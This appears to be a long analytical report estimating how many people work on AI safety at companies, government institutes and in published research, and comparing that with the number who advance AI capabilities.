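Todd's answer is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 guide. He said thousands of people work on misalignment, while the guide gives a figure of about 1,000 people researching alignment and control. The guide's author is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, presumably Todd himself. He may have included policy staff, engineers or part-time researchers in only one of the figures. The superforecaster's estimates might resolve this if they separate the risks, as the reader asked, and state which kinds of workers they include.

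## What AI companies and governments disclose about their safety staff

Some of the largest AI safety teams are at the companies that build the most capable systems, and those companies rarely publish how many people they employ on safety. In his 2025 tables, McAleese guessed that 40 people did technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. These guesses add up to 90 FTEs, or 15% of his technical total of 604. If the true numbers were twice as high, the total would be only about 700. It would be much higher if he had missed a few hundred people at one company, as he may have at Anthropic.

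### How McAleese counted company staff

One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that he knew of a few at each company. He acknowledged that the companies had been growing quickly and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

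By this rule, an engineer who spends half the week training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as zero. For policy institutes with a broad remit, McAleese instead tried to estimate the share of staff time spent on AI safety. Because he relied on published research agendas, his count is also more likely to include people who publish, and much of the safety work at companies never becomes a paper.

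The tables also have no rows for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer of AI models. They list ten non-technical FTEs each for DeepMind and OpenAI but none for Anthropic, which also has governance staff. The researcher from the Leverhulme Centre who disputed that centre's figure also objected to this uneven treatment of companies, and McAleese said he would add more companies.

### Google DeepMind

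DeepMind's safety researchers have disclosed more about their numbers than most. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described their group as the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk. They reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing, but didn't say how many people it had.

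A reader commenting on the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published in August 2024, asked how many people were on the team. The team member who had calculated the growth rates replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one draws the boundaries. That range excluded people working on the safety of current systems or on making models robust to deliberate attack.

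The growth rates are probably more reliable than the size, because the same person expected that drawing the team's boundaries differently would give similar rates. Together, the rates and the size imply that the team had three or four people at the end of 2016 and between 16 and 26 at the start of 2023, then nearly doubled in about 20 months.

If the team kept growing by 38% a year, it had between 43 and 71 people by September 2025, when McAleese put it at 30. That range is consistent with a reader's comment to him that the team had passed 40. His figure was the lowest that the team itself had considered defensible a year earlier. Some of the ten DeepMind employees he listed under governance may belong to the same team, since it also develops Google's policy on dangerous capabilities. Counting all ten would raise his figure to 40, which is still slightly low.

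The recruitment post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* describes the team as small relative to Google, which could mean 30 people or 300.

### OpenAI

The most specific figures for OpenAI come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but gave no number.

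The names of people who left OpenAI support Kokotajlo's account, although he was a critic of the company and had been gone for four months. Goldman lists eight who left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May. The two had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control systems far more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* names seven people who had left since November 2023, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. The two lists don't overlap, so together they name 15 people, compared with the 14 departures implied by Kokotajlo's figures. The names don't show whether the group originally had 30 members.

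The figure of 16 also counts only those who remained from an earlier group, so it leaves out anyone OpenAI had since hired for AGI safety. The company grew from 770 employees in late 2023, according to The Information, to 1,700 about a year later, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post cites Goldman's article for the claim that more than half of the AGI safety staff had left, but the article's figure was nearly half, and 14 out of 30 is 47%.

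McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 15 technical researchers in 2025 and listed ten more OpenAI staff in his non-technical table. Kokotajlo's count of 16 probably included governance researchers like himself, so it is better compared with McAleese's total of 25 than with his 15. Kokotajlo's 16 plus an unknown number of new hires could well be consistent with that total, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

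### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's safety staff is the hardest to estimate because the company has grown so much. The Information reported that it had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by the end of that year. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at more than 5,000 by November 2026. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product, so an outsider in 2021 could have counted much of it as safety staff and been roughly right.

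McAleese guessed that Anthropic had 15 safety researchers in 2022, about 18% of the 85 people it employed soon afterwards. The same share of 5,000 employees would be nearly 900 people, more than his total for technical safety staff across the whole field. Safety's share has almost certainly fallen, since a business of that size needs many salespeople and product engineers. But even 5% would be 250 people, six times his guess for 2025, and 1% would be 50.

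Anthropic has disclosed more about itself as part of selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes on its cover the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. US securities rules require a company to report how many people it employs if the number is material to investors, but they don't require a breakdown by type of research. Anthropic could therefore comply without saying how many of its employees work on safety.

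McAleese's figure of five FTEs at Meta covers a unit for "superintelligence alignment and safety", which he dated to 2025. It leaves out anyone who did similar work elsewhere in the company.

### Government institutes

Governments are easier to question than companies because members of a parliament can ask ministers for staff numbers, but the answers depend on the question. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written reply to a question about the British government's register of AI risks, technology minister Bhatti (2024) said that the unit responsible for the register had ten officials. He also said that the AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute had roughly 200 staff combined. That total included teams for regulation, strategy and international engagement, so readers can't tell from it how many people at the institute did research.

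The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, listed more than 100 technical staff on its website in mid-2026, and mentioned its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Another of its pages still gave the number of technical staff as "over 30", although that page included a news item from December 2025.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, gave a different total for the institute, roughly 100 employees. If the institute had more than 100 technical staff at the time, this was too low, and the reporter may have mistaken the number of technical staff for the total. McAleese's 2025 tables listed 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs at the institute. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean about 150 employees.

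His figure of 50 may have been too low, or the institute may have grown since. A narrow count would also leave out some of the 100, because the institute studies how AI could sway people's opinions and how society can adapt to AI, as well as whether AI systems might escape human control.

The institute's budget is a poor substitute for a staff count. At FHI's 2014 cost of £77,000 per researcher, £66 million a year would pay for about 860 people. The Star gives a top salary of £145,000 for staff below the senior leaders. Even 100 people on that salary would earn £14.5 million in total, less than a quarter of the budget. Dividing a budget by the cost per researcher works better for small charities than for an institute that also funds outside research and runs large computing experiments.

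The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is smaller. The Star reports that it would receive about $10 million in 2026, but doesn't give its headcount. The money would cover 40 people at $250,000 each if the centre spent it on nothing else. McAleese guessed that it had ten full-time-equivalent staff, all non-technical.

His figure of 50 FTEs for the European AI Office was also an outside estimate. Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have their own institutes, but none of them appears in the tables he first published. China's closest equivalent is probably the network that he listed with ten FTEs but that turned out to have no staff. He listed another five FTEs at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A better figure for China would have to come from the universities and institutes that employ the researchers.

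Reorganisations will make official figures harder to compare over time. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the British government was disbanding the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department. If a minister in the new department gives a total for AI officials, it will probably cover different teams from Bhatti's figure of 200.

### Why team names are a poor guide

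AI companies divide safety work among alignment researchers, evaluators, safeguards engineers who build filters against misuse, trust-and-safety staff who enforce the rules for users, and security engineers who protect the models from theft. A company with 40 alignment researchers, 20 evaluators, 50 safeguards engineers, 60 security engineers and 200 trust-and-safety reviewers could truthfully report between 40 and 370 safety staff, depending on which teams it counts.

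In 2024, for example, DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organisation included the AGI safety team, which did alignment research and evaluated dangerous capabilities. It also included Gemini Safety, which trained the company's current models to behave safely, and a group working on how AI should handle differences in people's values. The range of 30 to 50 covered only the AGI safety team. Someone counting staff from profiles that name the larger organisation could easily include the other groups.

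The team didn't sharply separate its work from Gemini Safety's. When a reader argued that the team should concentrate on defending present-day models against attack, a team member disagreed, saying that most of the work needed to make current products safe had little relevance to the problems AGI safety researchers study. The team member guessed that a team doing only such work would make progress about ten times more slowly. If that is right, some Gemini Safety staff would belong in a narrow count, but including all of them would greatly inflate it.

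Research can also move between teams. Sebastian Farquhar, a member of the AGI safety team, led a study on detecting false answers by checking whether a model's responses are consistent. Other teams at Google then continued the work, and the people who did so may never be counted as safety researchers. Goldman similarly reports that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models. An engineer who uses one of those methods to improve a product is doing work that a safety researcher might have done a year earlier.

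A reorganisation can change a count of safety staff without changing anyone's work. After OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, some of the remaining members moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, but a count of the team by name would have fallen to zero. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 avoids this problem because he counted people by what they worked on, which only someone with contacts inside the company could have done.

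Company teams also overlap with organisations that McAleese's tables list separately. Shah and colleagues name seven DeepMind researchers who had mentored trainees at MATS. Trainees work on their mentors' research topics and may publish with them, so a count based on authorship could include the same trainee under both DeepMind and MATS.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

A company could make its figures useful by reporting headcount by type of work instead of team name, with separate totals for alignment and interpretability research, evaluations, safeguards, security, trust-and-safety operations and policy. Outsiders could then add up the categories that fit their own definition of AI safety. Work that serves both safety and the product, such as training a model to follow instructions, would need its own category, because any rule for dividing it would be arbitrary.

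A company that publishes a total for its safety staff should date it, give it in both headcount and full-time equivalents, and say whether it includes contractors, interns and managers. The company should also give its total research staff, counted by the same rules, so that readers can see whether safety staff is growing faster or more slowly than research staff overall.

When a company changes which employees it counts as safety staff, it should recalculate the previous year's figures to match. Suppose it reports 60 safety staff one year and 90 the next, but 25 of the additional 30 are security engineers it moved into the safety division. The reported growth is 50%, but under the old definition the number rose from 60 to 65, or 8%. Companies would have more reason to relabel staff this way if the public began to judge them by the size of their safety teams.

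It would also help if companies published how many safety staff join and leave each year. If OpenAI had replaced all 14 people who left with new graduates, its total would have stayed at 30 while it lost much of its experience. Publishing half a dozen totals a year would reveal less to competitors about a company's plans than the job advertisements it already publishes. An outside auditor could check the totals against the payroll without releasing any names.

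The comment from DeepMind's team comes closer to this standard than most official figures, because it gave a range and named some of the safety work the range left out. The UK institute's figure of more than 100 separates technical staff from other staff, but has no upper limit and no breakdown by research area.

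## Counts of papers and research agendas

When employers don't disclose how many safety researchers they have, the papers those researchers publish offer another way to estimate the number. Papers are public and dated, and they usually name each author's employer. Searching them can also turn up academics who don't work for any organisation on McAleese's list. But converting papers into people takes two more numbers:

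Authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

Suppose 1,000 safety papers appear in a year, with five authors each. If every author worked on only one paper, there are 5,000 authors, but if every author worked on five, there are 1,000. Some of these authors spend only a few hours a week on safety, so neither number is a count of full-time researchers. People whose work never becomes a paper aren't counted.

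### Early paper counts

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019. They wrote queries for 11 topics, including ethics, policy, fairness and value alignment, and adjusted them until about 90% of the results they sampled from one database were relevant. They found strong growth in publications from 2015, mainly in research on interpretability and explainable AI.

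The 90% figure limits how many of the papers could be irrelevant, but it doesn't show how many relevant ones the queries missed. Juric and colleagues left out verification, for example, because they couldn't find a query that worked well enough. Their definition was also very broad. More than 1,000 of the papers had decision trees as a keyword and over 900 had fuzzy systems, older techniques that few people worried about superintelligence were studying. Meanwhile, much of the narrow field's work appeared only on blogs, and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

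Companies also keep some of their work private. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year. McAleese estimated that the three companies had 55 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 85 in 2025. Assuming one paper per researcher per year would therefore give a headcount between a third and a little over half of McAleese's estimates.

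Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons for leaving safety research unpublished. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it would help competitors, and details of a defence could help people get around it. Some staff may not want the trouble of writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper that wasn't on a company's website only if its first author worked at the company, so they could miss company researchers who helped with a university's project. Their first published version also left out some papers because of errors in their code.

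### Safety papers at ten conferences

The largest recent count is by Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?* They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning and AI generally (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase came after 2023, when there were 160 safety papers.

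Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract. This required separating safety from ethics. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They classed a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They put research on the reliability of narrower systems in a third class and all other machine learning in a fourth.

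A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, classified each paper into one of the four classes by its title and abstract. Silva and Oduro instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and it classified 3,172 papers as safety. A later version of the model, given longer instructions, then scored how central safety was to each of those papers. Removing papers that mentioned safety only in passing left 2,182 over the six years.

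To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4, repeat both steps on samples of 400 and 454 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to the paper, but kappa was only 0.46. It was low because most papers pass that test, so two models answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 72% of the time. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gives 0.79.

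One of the two authors then judged the cases where the models disagreed. This author sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on the centrality test and with Gemma in 18 of 30 on the first screening. The original model should have dropped all 18 of those papers. Nobody checked papers on which both models agreed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

The centrality test greatly increases the measured growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the safety share before this test was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year, and they take the parallel rise as evidence that the trend is real. This is good evidence that safety research grew, but it doesn't establish how much. The share rose by a factor of 13 with the test, because it started so close to zero, but would have risen by a factor of three or four without it, from roughly 2% to roughly 8%.

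### Why papers grew faster than staff

Even the lower growth rate for papers is hard to reconcile with growth in the number of people. McAleese's count of people in technical safety work roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, using a consistent list of organisations. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025.

Academics outside the listed organisations probably wrote many of the additional papers. Some may have been doing similar work before without being counted as safety researchers, because the definition of safety depends on the kind of system a paper studies. Research on deliberate attacks counts as reliability if the target is a narrow image classifier, but as safety if it is a large language model. A university group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have entered the safety count without hiring anyone or learning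 a new specialism.

The papers' topics fit this explanation. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, while by 2025 about 60% were about attacking or constraining them. Over the six years, 422 papers were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. As machine learning shifted towards language models, any count tied to highly capable systems would have risen even if researchers' interest in safety had stayed the same.

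A broader definition of safety would have produced a much higher starting count. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!*, which counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. Of the 4,317 papers that both pairs had classified, Roytburg and Miller put 1,882 under safety, while Silva and Oduro's first screening put only about 680 there. The two pairs agreed much more on ethics, where Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics.

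The conference count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. It probably undercounts work on testing models most. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers in six years whose main topic was evaluating dangerous capabilities, although three evaluation groups in McAleese's tables had 100 technical FTEs between them. These groups publish many of their results as reports rather than conference papers.

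### Safety's share of generative-AI papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger share of safety work. It examined generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It credited each institution with a fraction of each paper equal to that institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper.

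By this method, the universities produced 438 safety and reliability papers and the companies produced 255, about 12% and 17% of their respective totals. Strauss and colleagues compare these counts with 3,140 and 1,272 papers that they label "All Generative AI", which would make the shares 14% and 20%, but those larger figures appear to leave out the safety papers. Adding 438 to 3,140 gives 3,578, their total for the universities elsewhere in the paper, and the company figures add up in the same way.

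| | Silva and Oduro, 2025 only | Strauss and colleagues, universities | Strauss and colleagues, companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 1,282 | 438 | 255 |
| All papers examined | 20,160 | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety share | 6.4% | 12% | 17% |

Strauss and colleagues found higher shares partly because they divided by a smaller total. They selected papers with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, while Silva and Oduro included everything the conferences accepted, much of which has nothing to do with generative AI. The choice of companies also matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal of safety work, and Strauss and colleagues added papers and research posts from both companies' websites.

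Much of the remaining difference comes from the definition of safety research. Strauss and colleagues included bias, privacy, policy and general testing of models. Adding the ethics papers Silva and Oduro counted to their safety papers gives a combined share of 12.4% for 2025, almost the same as the share Strauss and colleagues found at universities. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two totals cover different kinds of papers.

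Strauss and colleagues' labels are also less certain. They first searched for words such as "control", "risk", "evaluation" and "testing", which appear in many papers unrelated to safety. They then removed most of the false matches with an OpenAI language model, but don't report checking its decisions against human judgement.

The figures for individual companies show that publication counts are a poor guide to staff numbers. After adjustment for authorship, OpenAI had 64 generative-AI papers over the whole period and Anthropic had 62, although OpenAI had more than twice as many employees in late 2023. Google DeepMind had 969 papers, but its annual output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it had begun to keep more research private. Its AGI safety team grew by more than a third in 2024, so anyone tracking its staff through publications could have wrongly concluded that the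 team was shrinking.

### Estimates for each research agenda

A reviewer can also read papers, rather than count them, to estimate how many people work on each line of research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) does this for many of the roughly 70 research agendas it covers, where an agenda is a group of projects with similar methods or aims. The team used papers, forum posts and other public information from the year to November 2025, and spent about two hours on each entry.

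| Research agenda | What researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out which parts of a neural network perform which computations | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
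| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

The precise figure of three is believable because the agenda is tiny and the review lists three people working on it. Estimates for larger agendas have wide ranges, and some agendas, including debate between AI systems and the theory of agents, have no estimate. Arb Research estimates more than 500 "in some sense" for iterative alignment, which improves a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs during training. Most large companies do this as part of product development, so a narrow count would exclude many of the 500.

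The estimates are useful for comparing agendas, but they can't be added up, because people and work can appear under several agendas, according to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website. For example, the entries "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names, and each has an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. Adding them would give 60 to 120 even if they describe one group of people. One of the ten, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also appears under three other agendas. Another is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who presumably spends little time on interpretability research.

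Adding up the counts for each agenda would be valid only if the reviewers had divided each person's time between agendas. They could not have learned how people spend their time from two hours of reading papers.

Adding the figures together could produce a large error. The 14 interpretability entries alone total 384 to 934 FTEs, while McAleese counted 604 for all of technical safety. The low estimates for all agendas add up to about 1,600, including the 500 for iterative alignment. Some of the excess may be people McAleese missed, but the review gives no way to separate them from people who appear twice.

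The review lists 22 papers and posts on control from one year, while Silva and Oduro found only two conference papers in six years with control as their main topic. They may have put related papers under other headings, such as monitoring, but most of the difference probably comes from work that never appeared in a conference's main track.

Working this fast can also introduce errors. A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own entry, pointed out that the titles of all three of its listed papers were invented, although the links led to real work. A listed criticism of the company's approach didn't exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. The reviewers, who had used language models to filter and format links, corrected the entry and said they watched the results closely.

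The number of links in the review rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers attribute this partly to having "looked harder", and estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, growth in the field would account for only about 60 of the 500 links added between 2024 and 2025.

### Lotka's law

Whether more researchers produce proportionally more papers is a separate question. In 2022 McAleese approached it with Lotka's law, a rule from the 1920s about how unevenly researchers publish:

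Y = C / X^n

Here Y is the number of researchers who have published X articles, C is the number who have published one, and n sets how quickly Y falls as X rises. n is usually about 2. McAleese found that 2.3 best fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, and he took C to be 80. The law then gives 80 people with one post, 80 / 2^2.3 ≈ 16 people with two posts, and 80 / 3^2.3 ≈ 6 people with three.

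To find the total number of posts, he multiplied each group by its number of posts and added the results:

Total posts = Σ X × (C / X^n) = C × Σ X^(1−n)

McAleese reported that doubling C doubles the total, and concluded that a field's output grows in proportion to its number of researchers. But C multiplies a sum that depends only on n and on the largest number of posts anyone writes, so if those two stay the same, doubling C doubles the total whatever the data are. He assumed that newcomers would include the same proportion of prolific authors as the existing field, but a study of productivity would need to measure that proportion.

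The result changes if newcomers publish less. Suppose that nobody writes more than ten posts, C doubles to 160, and n rises to 2.8. The number of authors then increases by 77%, from about 112 to 198, but the number of posts increases by only 48%, from about 183 to 271. McAleese fitted n once, so someone would still have to fit it separately for several years of the forum's growth to find out what really happens.

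Lotka's law is more useful for showing how much a count of authors depends on the minimum number of posts required. With McAleese's values, 80 of the 112 authors have written only one post, so requiring at least two reduces the count to 32. Some of the 80 may be full-time researchers who publish rarely, and others may have written a single post in their spare time. The law also cannot estimate how many researchers published nothing, since it has no value for X = 0.

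### Google Scholar labels

Researchers can list their fields of interest on their Google Scholar profiles. McAleese found about 45 profiles with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. That is growth of at least 88% a year, compared with the roughly 30% a year he estimated for non-technical staff.

The number of people using the label has clearly risen, but the amount of work may have risen much less. Once governments began writing rules for AI, many law professors who already studied technology regulation had a reason to add "AI governance" to their profiles, and they could do so without changing their research. The label also covers company lawyers and academics whose work has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But a count of profiles can miss staff at think tanks and campaign groups, who often write briefings instead of academic papers and may have no profile.

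The profiles can still help to find people missing from a list of organisations. In 2022 McAleese checked the 45 profiles and found about eight researchers who didn't work anywhere on his non-technical list, which helped him estimate a row for everyone else. If the same share of the 300 profiles belonged to people who worked elsewhere, there would be about 53 such people in 2025, when his tables no longer had that row. To find out how many of them work full-time on AI safety, a researcher would have to check the publications on each profile and then ask each person how they divide their time.

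## Safety researchers compared with researchers who advance AI

In 2022 Todd compared his estimate of about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, or 1,000 for every one in safety. McAleese mentioned the comparison in his first count that year but thought the 100,000 figure was far too high. He would count only people who push the state of the art forward as capability researchers. He didn't estimate how many there were, but thought they almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers.

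Todd's figure is close to Leech's estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI in 2020, so Todd may have meant everyone who does AI research. That would include a doctoral student who trains a standard neural network to read medical scans. The student doesn't work on safety or make the most advanced systems more capable, and McAleese would leave the student out of both groups.

### How many people develop AI

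Rathinam and Kinoshita of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. They counted people who directly contribute to designing, training, adjusting or deploying AI systems. CSET's older definition, which included whole occupations, would give nearly 28 million people, 54 times as many.

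To reach the new figure, experts labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand. Keyword rules and language models then labelled another 50,000, which Rathinam and Kinoshita used to train a classifier. They ran it on about 485 million US advertisements from 2010 to early 2026 to find the share of each occupation's advertisements that were for AI development, then multiplied that share by the number of people in the occupation. For example, about 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so 10,000 data scientists would add about 5,200 people to the total.

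This method assumes that the jobs employers advertise resemble the jobs people already hold, which Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI roles. The classifier may also make more mistakes in practice than it did in their test, which used only 108 advertisements, 45 of them for AI development. Their reported error rates imply that seven of the 50 advertisements it identified as AI development in that test were for other work. AI development made up less than 1% of advertisements in the full data for 2025, so even a low error rate could noticeably inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly included two in every 1,000 unrelated advertisements, those mistakes would account for a quarter of the 331,445 it found that year.

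The definition's breadth matters more than these errors for a comparison with safety researchers. It includes some project managers, and developers who build customer-service tools on top of an existing chatbot. Most of the 519,000 probably never work on the most capable models. The State of AI discusses an even larger figure from the property company CBRE, which put the AI-skilled workforce of the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026. CBRE used LinkedIn data, so the total depends on how people describe themselves. In the *South China Morning Post*, Hu reported an earlier estimate of roughly 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide.

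Applying McAleese's definition requires a count of people who do advanced research. A rough substitute is the number who publish at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports 25,677 authors on the 5,823 papers the conference accepted in 2025. Some of them are students who helped with a single paper, and some work on safety. The figure also misses researchers who published only at other conferences that year and company staff whose employers keep their work secret. Those staff may be doing the most to advance the state of the art.

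Leading companies would be the best source for the narrowest count, but outsiders mostly know only their total number of employees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says researcher headcount is relatively straightforward for companies to track and suggests that outside groups estimate it from public sources. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees by 2025. If a third of them did research, which is only a guess, it had about 1,000 researchers, compared with the 15 technical safety researchers McAleese listed there.

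### How the definition changes the ratio

Comparing a narrow count of one group with a broad count of the other can produce almost any ratio. For example, McAleese's count of 604 technical safety researchers and CSET's old figure of 28 million AI workers give a ratio of about one to 46,000. The comparisons below use groups of roughly similar breadth.

| Safety | Rest of AI | Others for each one in safety |
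|---|---|---|
| 100 technical researchers (Todd, 2022) | 100,000 capability researchers | 1,000 |
| 300 technical researchers (Todd's revised estimate) | 100,000 capability researchers | 333 |
| 3,000 people working on major AI risks | 519,000 US AI development workers | 173 |
| 15 technical researchers at OpenAI | 985 other researchers there, if a third of staff do research | 66 |
| 604 technical FTEs (McAleese, 2025) | 25,677 NeurIPS authors | 43 |
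| 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences, 2025 | 18,878 other papers | 15 |
| 438 safety papers on generative AI from six universities, broad definition | 3,140 other papers | 7 |

In the third row, 3,000 stands for 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand". That figure is worldwide, while the 519,000 covers only the United States, so a worldwide ratio of other researchers to safety researchers would be even larger. The NeurIPS row compares full-time equivalents with a headcount, which exaggerates the difference because many authors spend only part of their time on research.

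The last two rows compare the two groups most consistently, because in each the same people sorted all the papers by the same rules. But they count papers, and safety staff at policy institutes and evaluation groups publish few at conferences. If the 6.4% share of safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences also held for the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS, about 1,640 of them would have worked on a safety paper. That is more than twice McAleese's technical count, and most would be people he didn't list.

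For published research, the ratio is probably between seven and 43 to one. Todd's ratio of 1,000 to one instead compares the number of people working anywhere in AI with the number in a small group of safety organisations. He had already lowered it to 333 to one by the end of 2022, when he revised his safety estimate.

### Is the gap widening?

McAleese estimated in a 2025 count that the number of technical safety staff was growing by 21% a year. One reader thought capability research was growing faster, at 30% to 40% a year. The reader's evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers had doubled roughly every two years.

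If the rates were 21% and 35%, the number of capability researchers for each safety researcher would double in a little over six years:

Doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1.35 ÷ 1.21) ≈ 6.3 years

The ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers would double in nearly ten years if the number of capability researchers grew by 30% a year, and in less than five if it grew by 40%. The 21% growth rate for safety researchers is doubtful because McAleese's method overcounted them in the early years. Counting comparable organisations in 2022 and 2025 gives about 25%, which would lengthen the 6.3-year doubling time to nine years.

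The evidence for the faster rate is weaker still. OpenAI's growth is 78% a year, but companies that sell a popular product also hire salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so its research team may have grown much more slowly. Tripling over four years is 32% a year. Doubling every two years is 41% a year, but that rate is for papers, which can increase faster than researchers if each researcher writes more. The reader's 30% to 40% reasonably summarizes the last two rates, but neither measures the number of capability researchers.

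Counts of both safety and capability papers suggest instead that safety research is growing faster. At the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied, the total number of papers grew by roughly 24% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of safety papers more than doubled each year on average. Much of that increase probably came from academics whose existing work began to count as safety once they applied it to language models. Even so, anyone who uses paper counts to show that capability research is growing quickly should also use them to measure the growth of safety research.

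The ratio of safety researchers to people who advance the state of the art could be rising or falling. There is fairly good evidence that the number of safety researchers is growing by 20% to 30% a year, but there is no comparable measurement for the other group. Figures for the wider workforce don't show which way the ratio is moving. CBRE's total of AI-skilled workers rose by 45% in the year to June 2026, but LinkedIn users can add a skill to their profile without changing jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita found that job advertisements for AI developers fell in 2023, then recovered.

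McAleese's tables show non-technical staff growing faster than technical staff, from 86 to about 500 in three years, although part of that increase came from including more kinds of organisation. The same reader had thought governance work was growing even more slowly than technical safety.

### From imbalance to priority

People usually cite the ratio to persuade others to work on safety. They assume that advanced AI could do enormous harm and that research can reduce the danger. If both are true, one more researcher in such a small field can achieve a lot.

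Strictly, this argument depends on the number of safety researchers and not on the ratio. In the logarithmic model of progress, a newcomer to a field of N people adds k/N, where k measures how much the field's progress is worth. The number of capability researchers doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only to someone choosing between the two fields, who would compare:

Value in safety ÷ value in capabilities = (k for safety ÷ k for capabilities) × (capability researchers ÷ safety researchers)

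If there are 43 capability researchers for each safety researcher and k is the same for both fields, the newcomer would contribute 43 times as much in safety as in capabilities. But k probably differs between the fields. Someone who thinks alignment research is nearly hopeless would use a much lower k for safety, and someone who fears faster AI progress would use a negative k for capabilities.

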